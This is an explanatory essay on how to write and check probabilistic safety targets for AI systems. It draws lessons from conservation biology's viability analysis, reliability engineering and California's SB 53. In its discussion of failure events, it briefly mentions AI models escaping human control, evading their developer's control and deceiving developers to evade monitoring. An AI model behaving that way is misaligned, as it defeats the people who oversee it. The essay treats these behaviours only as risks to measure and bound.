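# Probabilistic long-horizon safety targets for AI systems: how to write them and how to verify them

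## The parts of a probabilistic safety target

A probabilistic safety target is a requirement that a system avoid a defined failure with a stated probability, over a stated period, despite stated threats. Aviation authorities write such targets for aircraft, nuclear regulators for power stations and conservation biologists for endangered species. Researchers have begun to argue for similar targets for advanced AI systems, which might enable large cyberattacks, help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control. If a target is complete, a developer can design a system to meet it and an outsider can check whether the system does. A complete target has five parts: the failure event, the probability, the horizon, the threats and the confidence.

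Four of the five parts appear in a definition from conservation biology. Shaffer (1981) wanted a criterion for judging whether a wild population had been successfully preserved. He defined a minimum viable population as the smallest isolated population with a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years despite four foreseeable kinds of threat: demographic chance (the luck of individual births and deaths), environmental chance (bad years for food or weather), genetic chance (inbreeding and lost variation) and natural catastrophes.

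The failure event here is extinction, which anyone can check by counting the animals. A population that dwindles to a handful has not yet failed. The required probability of avoiding extinction is 99%, and the horizon is 1,000 years. The target must hold despite the listed threats, but these don't include hunting or habitat clearing, so a population could meet the definition and still disappear because of either.

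Shaffer fixed the four parts of his definition first and left the population size as the unknown. *Minimum viable populations*, by Flather, Hayward and colleagues, describes the usual way to solve for it. A biologist simulates many possible futures with different starting numbers of animals to find the smallest number that meets the target. For an AI system, the unknown would be the design and its safeguards. The numbers in the target have to be chosen beforehand. Shaffer chose his "tentatively and arbitrarily", as Flather and colleagues note, and recognised that society as well as science had a say in them. His own study of Yellowstone's bears, *Determining Minimum Viable Population Sizes for the Grizzly Bear*, used 95% over 100 years instead and arrived at 35 to 70 bears.

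This definition is close to what engineers call "reliability". Electropedia's entry *reliability* (2015), part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard vocabulary, defines it as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. The interval can be measured in calendar time, operating cycles or distance travelled, but the entry requires the units to be clear. Electropedia's *reliability, measure* (2015) expresses this ability as a probability, usually assuming that the item works at the start. "Perform as required" has little meaning unless the requirement is written down, so SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)*, from an online guide to systems engineering, calls for an explicit definition of the function.

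The two definitions are similar except in how they treat threats. Shaffer's population must survive despite the threats he lists. An engineer's component must work under stated conditions, such as a stress level or a maintenance schedule, and failures outside those conditions do not count against it. This difference is small for a pump, but it can determine whether an AI system meets its target, because a developer who specifies "normal use" excludes every user who tries to defeat the safeguards. A safety target for AI therefore needs both a list of the threats the system must withstand and a description of the setting in which it must withstand them.

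### Probability and confidence

Neither definition includes the fifth part, a confidence level, but some engineering texts do. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1*, for example, makes it one of six elements of reliability. Two backup generators illustrate the reason for adding it.

Generator A has a long record of starting on 99 attempts out of 100, and its failures are random and independent. Generator B is new and comes from a factory that left a wiring defect in 1% of its units. Units with the defect never start and the others always do, but the buyer cannot tell by looking which kind he has. Generator A is "99% safe", whereas the buyer can only say he is 99% confident that generator B is safe.

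Both generators have a 1% chance of failing on the next start, but their risks differ over 500 starts. Generator A should fail about five times, and the chance that it fails at least once is above 99%. Generator B has a 99% chance of never failing and a 1% chance of failing every time. One successful start shows that generator B does not have the wiring defect, while generator A's chance of failure stays at 1% per start however many tests it passes. Copies of an AI model share the same weights, the numbers set during training, so an undiscovered flaw in a model can resemble the wiring defect because either every copy has it or none does.

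*Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) draws the same distinction in general terms, between uncertainty about how the system will behave in the world and uncertainty about the assessment of the system. Its example is the claim that a software component fails in fewer than one in 1,000 uses. Testing and analysis can raise an assessor's confidence in that claim but will almost never make the assessor certain, because the data may be incomplete or an assumption false.

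Some computer scientists used to deny that even the first kind of uncertainty applied to software. They argued that a program that fails on a given input will always fail on that input, so talk of probability was meaningless. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that nobody knows beforehand which inputs will cause failure or when they will arrive, and the probability describes that ignorance. They report that critics similarly resisted using probability for security, because attackers act deliberately rather than at random. The same reply only partly answers this objection. Nobody knows beforehand which inputs an attacker will choose, but attackers search for inputs that cause failure, so a failure probability measured on ordinary users is weak evidence of how often the software will fail under attack.

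A target should state confidence as a separate number because a developer can trade it against the probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer can claim that a system poses no cyber risk and struggle to make anyone confident of it, or claim that the risk stays below some figure and support that claim better. If the target gives only the probability, a developer can meet it with a strong claim based on weak evidence. In British nuclear practice, failure rates are already expected to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A study group, two of whose members co-wrote *Confidence* (2007), recommended a matching duty to be as confident as reasonably practicable that the stated rate is true. The industry had not adopted it when that paper appeared. Combining the two numbers into one judgement is harder, and belongs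 with the discussion of evidence for very demanding targets.

### From a failure rate to a survival probability

Targets come in two forms, a probability over a whole horizon or a rate per unit of exposure, and a reader must be able to move between them. The failure rate, written λ, is the chance of failure per unit of exposure, given no failure so far. Suppose that it stays constant. Cut the horizon T into short steps of length d. The system survives one step with probability 1 − λd, and survives all T/d of them with probability (1 − λd) multiplied by itself T/d times. As the steps shrink, the product approaches

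S(T) = exp(−λT)

where S(T) is the probability of reaching time T without a failure. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, works an example with λ = 0.01 per hour. After 100 hours the chance of having failed is 63%. Simple multiplication of 0.01 by 100 would have given 100%.

When λT is small, the cumulative risk is approximately λT. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a proposal to cap an AI company's risk of an irreversible loss of human control at about 1% a month. Over twelve months, that rate gives a cumulative risk of 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%, close to the 12% given by multiplication.

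Solving the formula for λ gives the rate that a target permits, λ = −ln S(T) / T. Shaffer's target of 99% over 1,000 years allows an extinction rate of about one in 100,000 a year. The grizzly criterion of 95% over 100 years allows about one in 2,000 a year, some fifty times as much. At a constant rate of one in 2,000, a population would have only about a 60% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

Few real systems keep a constant rate, and AI systems, with their frequent updates and changing users, are unlikely to. The general form replaces λT with the accumulated rate H(T), the area under the curve of λ from the start to T:

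S(T) = exp(−H(T)), where H(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt

IEEE's reference page *Hazard Function* gives this relation. As a shortcut, NIST recommends treating the rate as constant within each week or month and adding up each period's contribution to H. If a system runs for six months at 0.1% a month, and an update then raises the rate to 1% a month for six more, H is 0.006 + 0.06 = 0.066, and the chance of failure over the year is 6.4%. Someone who measured the rate in the first month and assumed it would stay the same would have predicted 1.2%.

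A rate's unit of exposure, such as flight-hours or plant-years, matters as much as the rate itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects limits from several industries. US aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulation treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Comparing these limits requires knowing how many hours the aircraft fly, and even then one limit is for aircraft failures and the other is for a person's death.

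Rates per use are the least informative about long-term risk, because that risk also depends on the number of uses. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of getting through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or nearly exp(−np). Suppose an AI service causes the failure event once in a billion requests. At a million requests a day, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 31%. At ten million, it is 97%, although the system has not changed. A developer's promised rate per request therefore implies a yearly risk only if someone also limits or forecasts the traffic.

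Some of the danger from AI may not accumulate with use or time. Gan separates the risk of operating a model of a given capability, which grows with each month, from the risk of training a stronger one, which grows with each step in capability. If a developer takes twice as long to make the same advance, only the operating risk increases, so a target written solely per month would miscount the training risk.

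### A vague goal rewritten

Barrett and colleagues examined a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Its main claim was that deploying the AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". As an alternative they sketched a claim that puts a ceiling on the probability of cyber harm above a certain cost or number of deaths. That supplies the failure event and the probability, but the horizon and the threats are still missing. With all five parts, the goal might read:

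> In the 12 months after the system is released through the developer's own online service, there must be at most a 0.1% probability that it materially contributes to a cyber incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage, or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. This bound covers misuse by criminals and state-backed groups, attempts to bypass the safeguards, theft of the model, and harmful action by the system itself. The evidence must support the bound with at least 95% confidence.

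The size of the harm follows California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which use those figures to define catastrophic risk (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). The other numbers are placeholders. Omitting any of the five parts would allow a dispute that the other four cannot settle.

| Part removed | What becomes undecidable |
|---|---|
| Failure event | Whether a $200 million theft, or a hospital shutdown in which nobody dies, misses the target |
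| Probability | Whether a chance of one in 20 is as acceptable as one in 20,000 |
| Horizon | Whether the 0.1% is for a month or a decade; at 0.1% a month, a decade carries an 11% chance of failure |
| Threats | Whether an attack with a stolen copy of the model counts against the developer |
| Confidence | Whether a week of clean tests is enough to claim success |

"Materially contributes" still needs a rule of causation, and Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with the legal test of whether the harm would have happened but for the model. They also observe that a 12-month period suits a company's business cycle but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

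### Why developers use capability thresholds

AI developers have mostly set capability thresholds instead, which require extra safeguards once a model can do a specified task, such as automating a cyberattack from start to finish. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks. Fully quantitative limits are much rarer, and one developer's framework scored 0% on that criterion in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

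The main reason is that risk is harder to measure than capability. A developer can test a model's capabilities before release, but the model's risk also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues add that past incidents provide little data, so estimates rest on modelling and expert judgement, and that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. A company facing a numerical limit would also be tempted to produce a low estimate.

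These are good reasons not to let a risk estimate alone decide a release, but weaker reasons to have no target, since a capability threshold chosen without one could correspond to almost any level of risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended in 2024 that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues found that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. In cyber security, OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect from it, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

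## What conservation biology learned from persistence targets

Conservation biologists have written numerical survival targets since 1981, long enough that the periods covered by some of their forecasts have ended. They have argued about which numbers to choose, whether anyone can estimate the probabilities, and whether a single population size could protect every species.

### Who chose the numbers

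Flather and colleagues report that biologists most often accepted a 5% risk of extinction over 50 to 100 years, rather than Shaffer's target of a 99% chance of persistence over 1,000 years. Shaffer himself had used roughly the same 5% standard for the grizzly bear. Traill, Brook and colleagues (2010), in *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world*, describe a similar convention, a 90% chance of persistence over 100 years, as arbitrary.

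Reed, O'Grady and colleagues (2003), in *Estimates of minimum viable population sizes for vertebrates*, estimated how large a population each of 102 species needs for a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations. That is 40 years for an animal with a one-year generation and 1,000 years for one with a 25-year generation. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, later proposed this target as a common standard because published studies had used inconsistent probabilities and durations, and because genetic damage from inbreeding accumulates over generations rather than years.

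The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) uses extinction probabilities to identify threatened species for its Red List. Under Criterion E, a species is Vulnerable if its chance of extinction is at least 10% within 100 years. It is Endangered at 20% within 20 years or five generations, and Critically Endangered at 50% within 10 years or three generations, whichever period is longer, up to 100 years. The biologists Georgina Mace and Russell Lande had proposed similar figures in 1991. IUCN chose the thresholds through consultation and acknowledges that they have no formal justification. A species with a 9% risk of extinction over a century would not qualify for any of the three categories under Criterion E, but it would fail a target of 95% persistence over the same period.

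Assessors rarely rely on Criterion E. Traill and colleagues noted in 2010 that no threatened species on the Red List had been classified on viability analysis alone. Guidance from COSEWIC (2010), the committee that assesses Canada's wildlife, lets assessors use the criterion when they can estimate the risk robustly. Its example is a forest species whose entire habitat is expected to be logged within 20 years.

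Some recovery plans set a numerical limit on extinction risk. Under the US National Marine Fisheries Service's 2010 plan for the fin whale, which followed a workshop on recovery criteria for large whales, the species can move from "endangered" to "threatened" once the population in each ocean basin has at least 500 mature animals and no more than a 1% chance of extinction in 100 years. To leave the list, it must have less than a 10% chance of becoming endangered again within 20 years. The population count is useful because surveyors can check it, whereas the extinction probability has to come from a model.

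| Extinction risk | Who set the figure | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in 1,000 years | Shaffer | How large a population must be |
| 5% in 100 years | Shaffer for grizzly bears, then convention | How large a population must be |
| 1% in 40 generations | Reed and colleagues | How large a population must be, for comparison across species |
| 10% in 100 years | IUCN | Whether a species counts as Vulnerable |
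| 1% in 100 years | US National Marine Fisheries Service | Whether the fin whale can stop counting as endangered |

All five figures rest on judgement or convention, and the choice of figure has large effects. Traill and colleagues used models of 1,198 species and found that raising the target from 50% to 90% survival could increase the median population required by up to 10,000 animals. Extending the horizon from 10 to 1,000 years also added many thousands.

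### How a viability analysis works

Population viability analysis estimates the probability that a population will die out by a given date. The simplest version needs only yearly counts. The analyst takes the natural logarithm of each count and subtracts the logarithm of the previous one. The average of these yearly changes is the growth rate, μ. Their standard deviation, σ, measures how much good years differ from bad ones. A simulated population then moves from one year to the next by

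ln N(t+1) = ln N(t) + μ + σε

where N is the number of animals and ε is a new random draw each year from the standard normal distribution.

Catastrophes such as epidemics and fires need a separate rule, because a normal distribution makes extremely bad years too rare. For example, the analyst might give each simulated year a 1% chance of killing 90% of the animals. More elaborate programs also simulate individual births, deaths and inbreeding.

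The analyst next picks a quasi-extinction level, a low count to treat as failure. Hakoyama (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk*, explains that the simple model requires one because a population that changes by a proportion each year can shrink forever without reaching zero. Finally, a computer runs the simulation hundreds or thousands of times, and the estimated risk is the fraction of runs that reach the quasi-extinction level within the horizon.

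Suppose a population has 500 animals and no average growth or decline, so μ is zero. The quasi-extinction level is 50 and the horizon is 100 years. In so simple a case, the standard formula for this model gives approximately the result that many simulations would:

P = 2Φ(−ln(500/50) / (σ√100))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The first two columns of the table show how the risk changes with σ. The third solves the same formula for the starting number that would meet a target of 95% over 100 years.

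| σ | Risk of falling to 50 within 100 years | Starting number needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2% | 360 |
| 0.15 | 12% | 950 |
| 0.20 | 25% | 2,500 |
| 0.30 | 44% | 18,000 |

A σ of 0.10 means that population size typically changes by about 10% from one year to the next. If the true σ is 0.20, a population that would comfortably meet the target at 0.10 misses it by a wide margin.

A biologist with eleven annual counts, and so ten yearly changes, could not tell these cases apart. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% confidence interval for the true σ runs from about 0.10 to 0.27. The corresponding risk runs from 3% to 40%, and the required population from about 380 to 11,000. Even these risk and population ranges assume the biologist knows the growth rate is exactly zero.

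The ten years of data would also reveal little about catastrophes. A disease with a 1% chance of striking each year has a 63% chance of striking at least once in a century. If it kills 90% of a population of 500, the population drops straight to the quasi-extinction level. But a ten-year record has a 90% chance of containing no outbreak.

Short records can make estimates of the minimum population biased as well as imprecise. Reed and colleagues found that doubling the length of the study raised the estimate by about 67%, because short studies miss some of the bad years and understate σ. Short records can also make the estimate too high, because many populations grow faster when they are sparse, which protects them, and this effect is hard to detect in a few years of counts. Flather and colleagues describe an analysis of 1,198 populations in which short records gave minimum sizes about ten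 times larger than long records did. A biologist with a short record therefore can't assume that the estimate needs adjusting in a particular direction.

### Testing the forecasts

Brook, O'Grady and colleagues (2000) ran the largest early test, in *Predictive accuracy of population viability analysis in conservation biology*. They collected long-term records of 21 populations (11 mammal, eight bird, one reptile and one fish). They fitted models to the first half of each record with five widely used computer programs, then compared the forecasts with what happened in the second half.

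Only one of the populations had died out, so the researchers could not test extinction forecasts directly. Instead they used each model to calculate several population sizes, such as the size that the population had a 50% chance of falling below. The researchers could pool the results because the predicted risk was the same for every population, even though the sizes differed. If the forecasts were right, about half of the 21 populations should have fallen below their own 50% size.

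| Predicted chance of falling below the level | Populations expected to do so | Populations that did, across the five programs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.9 | 16 to 19 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 8 to 11 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 1 to 4 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and Brook and colleagues called the forecasts "surprisingly accurate". The test shows that the method had no large, consistent bias over the periods covered, but it provides much weaker support for low probabilities. Four populations crossed one program's 10% levels, nearly twice the expected number, and the program still passed. At a forecast risk of 1%, we would expect about 0.2 failures among 21 populations, and even if the true risk were 3%, there would be a better than even chance of seeing none.

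Brook and colleagues also chose populations with at least ten years of good data, which many endangered species lack. They warned that the forecasts could fail if birth and death rates changed substantially or if the modeller overlooked a possible catastrophe. In a 2001 reply, *The use and abuse of population viability analysis*, Coulson and colleagues argued that forecasts would be accurate only if the data were extensive and reliable, and if birth and death rates either kept their past pattern or changed predictably. They added that catastrophes had probably caused many extinctions, but that estimates of their frequency were unreliable.

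Egyptian vultures in Spain illustrate both problems. In *How Accurate Are Population Predictions?*, Ferrer, García-Macía and colleagues (2025) revisited a 2009 analysis of deaths at wind farms, which they interpreted as forecasting that the birds would disappear from the Iberian Peninsula by 2021. Instead, the number of breeding pairs rose from 1,529 in 2008 to 1,612 in 2021, although the small population in Andalusia fell from 33 pairs to 28.

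Some of the error came from the original estimates. The forecasters had about four years of data on turbine deaths and left the uncertainty in those data out of their simulations. They also assumed that every pair nesting within 15 kilometres of a wind farm faced the same danger, whereas a few badly placed turbines cause most collisions. Conditions also improved. The Andalusian authorities detected 205 cases of illegal poisoning in 2006 but only 21 in 2019, operators began stopping turbines when large birds approached, and conservationists started feeding some of the vultures. Wider confidence intervals would have accounted for the estimation errors but not for changes missing from the model. Some of the researchers belong to the foundation that designed the wind-farm monitoring, so an independent check of the turbine figures would be useful.

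### How much data a horizon needs

Extinction forecasts can be accurate on average but imprecise for a single species. In 1999, as Hakoyama recounts, Donald Ludwig warned that short records leave very wide confidence intervals around an extinction probability. The intervals often covered most of the range from 0 to 1. After the test on 21 populations, Ellner and colleagues objected that although the forecasts were nearly unbiased on average, those for individual species were still too uncertain to be of much practical use. Brook and colleagues replied that viability analysis was still the most transparent quantitative tool available.

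John Fieberg and Stephen Ellner worked out in 2000 how much data a population forecast needs. If yearly changes have a standard deviation of σ, a growth rate estimated from n of them has a standard error of σ/√n. That error repeats every year, so over T years it grows to Tσ/√n. Good and bad years partly cancel, so the effect of random yearly variation grows only to σ√T. The ratio of the two is √(T/n), so when the forecast horizon is as long as the record, uncertainty about the trend is as large as the effect of random yearly variation.

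Ellner and Holmes (2008), in *Commentary on Holmes et al. (2007)*, give the resulting 95% confidence interval for an estimated risk P̂:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(P̂) ± 1.96√(T/n))

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, turning a probability back into a position on the normal curve. If the estimated risk is 10% and the record is as long as the horizon, the interval runs from 0.06% to 75%. If the record is ten times as long as the horizon, it narrows to between 3% and 25%. Fieberg and Ellner concluded that reliable forecasts usually reach only 10–20% as far ahead as the record reaches back. A 100-year target would then need 500 to 1,000 years of counts. This is a best case, because the formula assumes perfect counts and a known σ.

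Holmes and colleagues seemed to contradict this in 2007, when they examined more than 100 twenty-year records of vertebrates and found many narrow intervals for forecasts of 20 to 50 years. Ellner and Holmes, who had been on opposite sides, showed in a joint commentary that both findings were correct. An estimated risk between 25% and 75% has a very wide interval whatever the value of σ. But when σ is small, the population's path is steadier, so the risk is close to 0 or 1 at most dates and fewer forecasts fall in that middle range. The median σ in Holmes's records was 0.08, whereas the studies with the worst intervals typically had values of 0.3 to 0.7.

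Their formula can be applied to a population that shrinks by an average of about 10% a year. Suppose biologists have 25 annual counts and want to know whether the population will fall to a tenth of its present size, which should take about 23 years at that rate.

| σ | 95% interval for the risk within 10 years | 95% interval for the risk within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Below 0.01% | 98% to nearly 100% |
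| 0.25 | 0.4% to 42% | 19% to nearly 100% |

The biologists can be confident that the steadier population will not reach the level within 10 years and will reach it within 50. The outcome is hard to predict only for dates near 23 years. For the more variable population, neither the 10-year nor the 50-year forecast is very useful.

Hakoyama concludes, more hopefully, that limited data can establish a risk if it is low enough or high enough. He derived confidence intervals that also allow for uncertainty in σ and applied them to two 64-year records of Japanese eel harvests. The estimated extinction risk was far below the Criterion E thresholds, with narrow intervals. The eel is listed as Endangered because its numbers have fallen, but a large population can shrink for a long time and still be far from extinction.

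Biologists can establish that a risk is low only if their estimate is much lower than the target. Under the simplified formula, a biologist with 100 years of counts who wanted 95% confidence that the risk over the next 100 years was below 1% would need an estimate of about one in 28,000. An estimate that small depends heavily on the assumptions that yearly changes follow a normal distribution and that the future resembles the past. Ellner and Holmes caution that projections of 25 to 100 years are generally problematic if they consider only ordinary variation between years. Inbreeding, catastrophes, new predators and habitat loss add risk, but they widen the interval only if the modeller includes them.

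For these reasons, according to Flather and colleagues, many biologists came to prefer using viability analysis to rank risks or compare ways to protect a species. An error in the assumed climate may affect two protection plans about equally and leave their order unchanged. Brook and colleagues objected that conservation costs money, so a manager needs to know how much a plan would reduce the risk as well as which plan is better. *A comparison of population viability measures* reports that the method still draws criticism for its precision and quality but is still used to assess threats and management options.

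### The dispute over 5,000 adults

If estimates for individual species are so uncertain, a general rule might work better. In their 2010 review, Traill and colleagues used two surveys of viability estimates and an argument from genetics to conclude that populations need "at least 5000 adult individuals".

Reed and colleagues surveyed 102 vertebrate species and found a median minimum viable population of 5,816 adults and a mean of 7,316. In *Minimum viable population size*, Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007) gathered published estimates for 212 species and adjusted them to a common target of a 99% chance of persistence over 40 generations. The median was 4,169, with a 95% confidence interval of 3,577 to 5,129.

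The genetic argument is based on effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate as the real one. An earlier calculation had given about 500 as the effective size needed to preserve the ability to evolve. Because effective size averages around a tenth of the number of adults, 500 corresponds to roughly 5,000 adults.

*A Magic Number?* (Clabby 2010) quotes Traill as saying that it would often make sense to "abandon hopeless-case species" and spend the money elsewhere. The review also suggested that funders could consider how far a population was below 5,000, so a viable species could lose its protection under a poor rule.

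Flather and colleagues reanalysed the data and found wide variation around the medians. Among the 102 vertebrates, individual estimates and their uncertainty ranged from 425 to 54,712 animals, and for about 60% of the species the range did not include 5,000. Nine adjusted estimates for the grizzly bear alone ran from 395 to 44,259. Traill's interval of 3,577 to 5,129 describes the precision of the survey's median and doesn't show how many animals any particular species needs.

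Much of the vertebrate figure was also extrapolation. Reed and colleagues adjusted each estimate to what they would have expected from 40 generations of data, but biologists had studied half of the species for less than two generations. At a 67% increase for every doubling of study length, adjusting from two generations to 40 multiplies an estimate by about nine. Flather and colleagues found no theoretical reason to expect estimates for every species to increase with study length at the same rate.

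The choice of populations also had a large effect on the estimates. In the analysis of 1,198 populations by Brook, Traill and Bradshaw (2006), the median population size needed for a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations was 1,181. When Flather and colleagues kept only the populations with fairly stable numbers, the median fell to 355. Some of the original models gave minimum sizes of more than a billion for common birds such as the rook, which suggests a fault in the method.

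Their broader objection was that population size matters little when something is steadily killing the animals. The passenger pigeon once numbered 3 to 5 billion but went extinct, while the Puerto Rican parrot was increasing with fewer than 100 mature birds. Brook, Traill and Bradshaw had themselves found that the minimum population size depended more on variation in the local environment than on a species' biology, and the 2007 survey described the required size as "context-specific". Those findings are hard to reconcile with a single minimum for every species.

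Defenders of a general rule replied that conservationists rarely have the time or money to analyse each species separately. Frankham and colleagues argued that without generalisations, politicians and officials usually make the decision unscientifically. They also thought ecologists exaggerated the differences between species, since inbreeding harms most species that normally breed with non-relatives. They raised the recommended effective population size from 500 to at least 1,000, which would mean 5,000 to 10,000 adults at their default ratios of effective size to number of adults.

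The genetic argument is the better case for a general minimum population size because it relies on a process that many species share. But it gives only the number of animals a population needs to keep its genetic variation, not the probability that the population will survive hunting, disease or habitat loss for a stated period. Flather and colleagues agreed that long-term survival would probably require thousands of animals, but they objected to treating 5,000 as a line between safe and unsafe populations.

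### What carries over to other systems

The clearest lesson from the dispute is to standardise the target but let the means of meeting it vary. Steven Beissinger, one of Flather's co-authors, told Clabby that policymakers might need clearer standards for acceptable risk and the number of years it covers, even if no single population size would work. An AI regulator could similarly set a common failure probability and horizon without assuming that the same capability threshold or safeguard would achieve them in every system. A model that only a few vetted researchers can use faces different threats from one that anyone can download, just as two populations of 5,000 animals face different threats.

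The test design that Brook and colleagues used could also work for AI systems. Before each release, a developer could forecast the number of minor safety failures that the system had a 50% chance of exceeding in its first three months. If the forecasts were accurate, about half of the systems would exceed them over many releases. A much larger share would suggest that the developer was consistently too optimistic. As with the 21 populations, though, the test would reveal little about failures with a probability of one in 1,000.

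Ecologists can observe many populations of the same or similar species in different places, and a drought that hits one may miss another. Brook and colleagues relied on this when they treated their 21 cases as independent. AI developers largely lack this advantage. A thousand deployments of one AI model may count as a single case, because an attack that succeeds on one copy may succeed on all of them. Older models provide some comparison, but each may differ from its successor in the capabilities that matter most.

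Quasi-extinction levels are harder to transfer to AI. They work because a population must pass through low numbers on its way to zero, so biologists can measure the decline before extinction. An AI developer could count a lesser event, such as a user bypassing one safeguard, as failure. This would help with harms that normally require such a bypass, but the developer would get no warning of an attacker who steals the model and runs it without safeguards.

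The finding that forecasts reach only 10–20% as far ahead as the record reaches back comes from a model of fluctuating populations. The percentage therefore does not apply to AI, but the reasoning behind it does. An error in the estimated average failure rate affects every month of the forecast, while lucky and unlucky months tend to cancel out. A developer who estimates a failure rate from three months of operating data and projects it over ten years repeats any error in that rate 120 times.

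## Defining the failure and the threats covered

The definition of an AI failure event must specify the type and size of harm, the required causal link between the harm and an AI system, and which victims and systems count. The causal link matters because investigators might agree on how many people died in a disaster involving AI but disagree about whether an AI system caused the deaths.

American nuclear-weapon designers used one measurement to specify both the type and size of harm. According to *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012), they defined failure as an accidental nuclear yield equivalent to more than 4 pounds of TNT. When a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966, conventional explosives in the weapons went off and scattered radioactive material. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.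 An accident like this doesn't count as a failure under the definition, because no weapon produced a nuclear yield. A target that also limits contamination needs a second failure event.

### The edges of California's definition

The harm figures in the earlier example of a complete target come from California's SB 53, a 2025 law whose definition of "catastrophic risk" a drafter can borrow and tighten. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

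The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

| Case | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| A poison-gas attack, planned with a model's expert help, seriously injures 50 people | No, the definition requires more than 50 |
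| A gang directs a model through each step of a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage | Probably not, because humans supervised the attack |
| An unsupervised AI agent steals $10 million from each of 200 companies | Unclear, because this could be one incident or 200 |
| A model repeats weapon instructions that are also in a library book | No, because the law excludes information available from other public sources |
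| A model gives weapon instructions that only rival models also give | Possibly, because other foundation models do not count as public sources |

The gang's cyberattack is the most important case that SB 53 leaves out for anyone writing a safety target. Its victims lose as much as they would to an autonomous attack, and an outsider may struggle to tell how closely the gang supervised the model. A target meant to cover criminal misuse can use SB 53's figures but not its list of behaviours.

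Whether the definition covers the theft from 200 companies depends on the words "single incident". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier version that counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have covered the thefts more clearly. That version required more than 100 casualties. Legislators later halved that number and narrowed the wording to a single incident.

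Defining the causal link between a model and a catastrophe is harder than defining the catastrophe's size. SB 53 does not define "materially contribute". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts the law with New York's proposed RAISE Act, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That wording would exclude many catastrophes, since releasing a model can contribute to an attack that was never likely. The legal test mentioned earlier, whether the harm would have happened but for the model, has a weakness when attackers have a choice of models. If any of five rival models could have helped with the same attack, each developer could claim that the harm would have happened without its model.

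A drafter should also drop the word "foreseeable". It makes sense in a law about a company's duties, but a failure event should depend on what happened, and an outsider can count casualties more easily than judge what a developer ought to have expected. With these changes, the failure event might read:

> A failure is an incident anywhere in the world that meets two conditions. First, it kills or hospitalizes more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property losses at 2026 prices. Second, an independent panel finds that the system made the harm substantially more likely or more severe than it would have been if no comparable AI model had existed. Attacks by the same group using the same method count as one incident.

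Because the comparison is with a world that has no comparable model, none of the five developers can use the others' models as an excuse. A developer can also miss its target because of an attack it could not have prevented alone, which some developers will consider unfair.

The panel may take months to reach a finding, so a target can also include smaller events that are quicker to recognise. SB 53's "critical safety incidents", which developers must normally report within 15 days of discovery, are candidates. One kind is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Another is the theft of a model's weights, but only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A safety target should count the theft itself, because the developer loses control of the model at that point.

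### Whose risk, and compared with what

A probability means little unless the reader knows what it covers. *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes a military study from the early nuclear era that put the chance of an accidental explosion at one in 10 million for one weapon over its lifetime in storage. For weapons loaded onto aircraft, the same study put the chance that a hydrogen bomb would go off in any decade at one in five. By the late 1960s, officials could not always tell whether a quoted probability was for one weapon or all of them, or for a year or a lifetime, so they could not agree on which designs were safe enough.

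The same confusion could arise with AI. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 0.1% a year on the chance of the failure event, and each customer's installation of a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it in a year. Each model has 600 customers, each developer has three such models, and the industry has five such developers. One developer wants to release another model. Most of its users would otherwise use an equally capable rival, so the release would raise the industry's total risk by only 0.01 percentage points.

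| What the limit applies to | Chance of failure in a year | Verdict at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One installation | 0.0001% | Meets |
| One model, with all its copies | 0.06% | Meets |
| One developer's three models | 0.18% | Misses |
| The industry's 15 models | 0.9% | Misses |
| The risk added by the new model | 0.01% | Meets |

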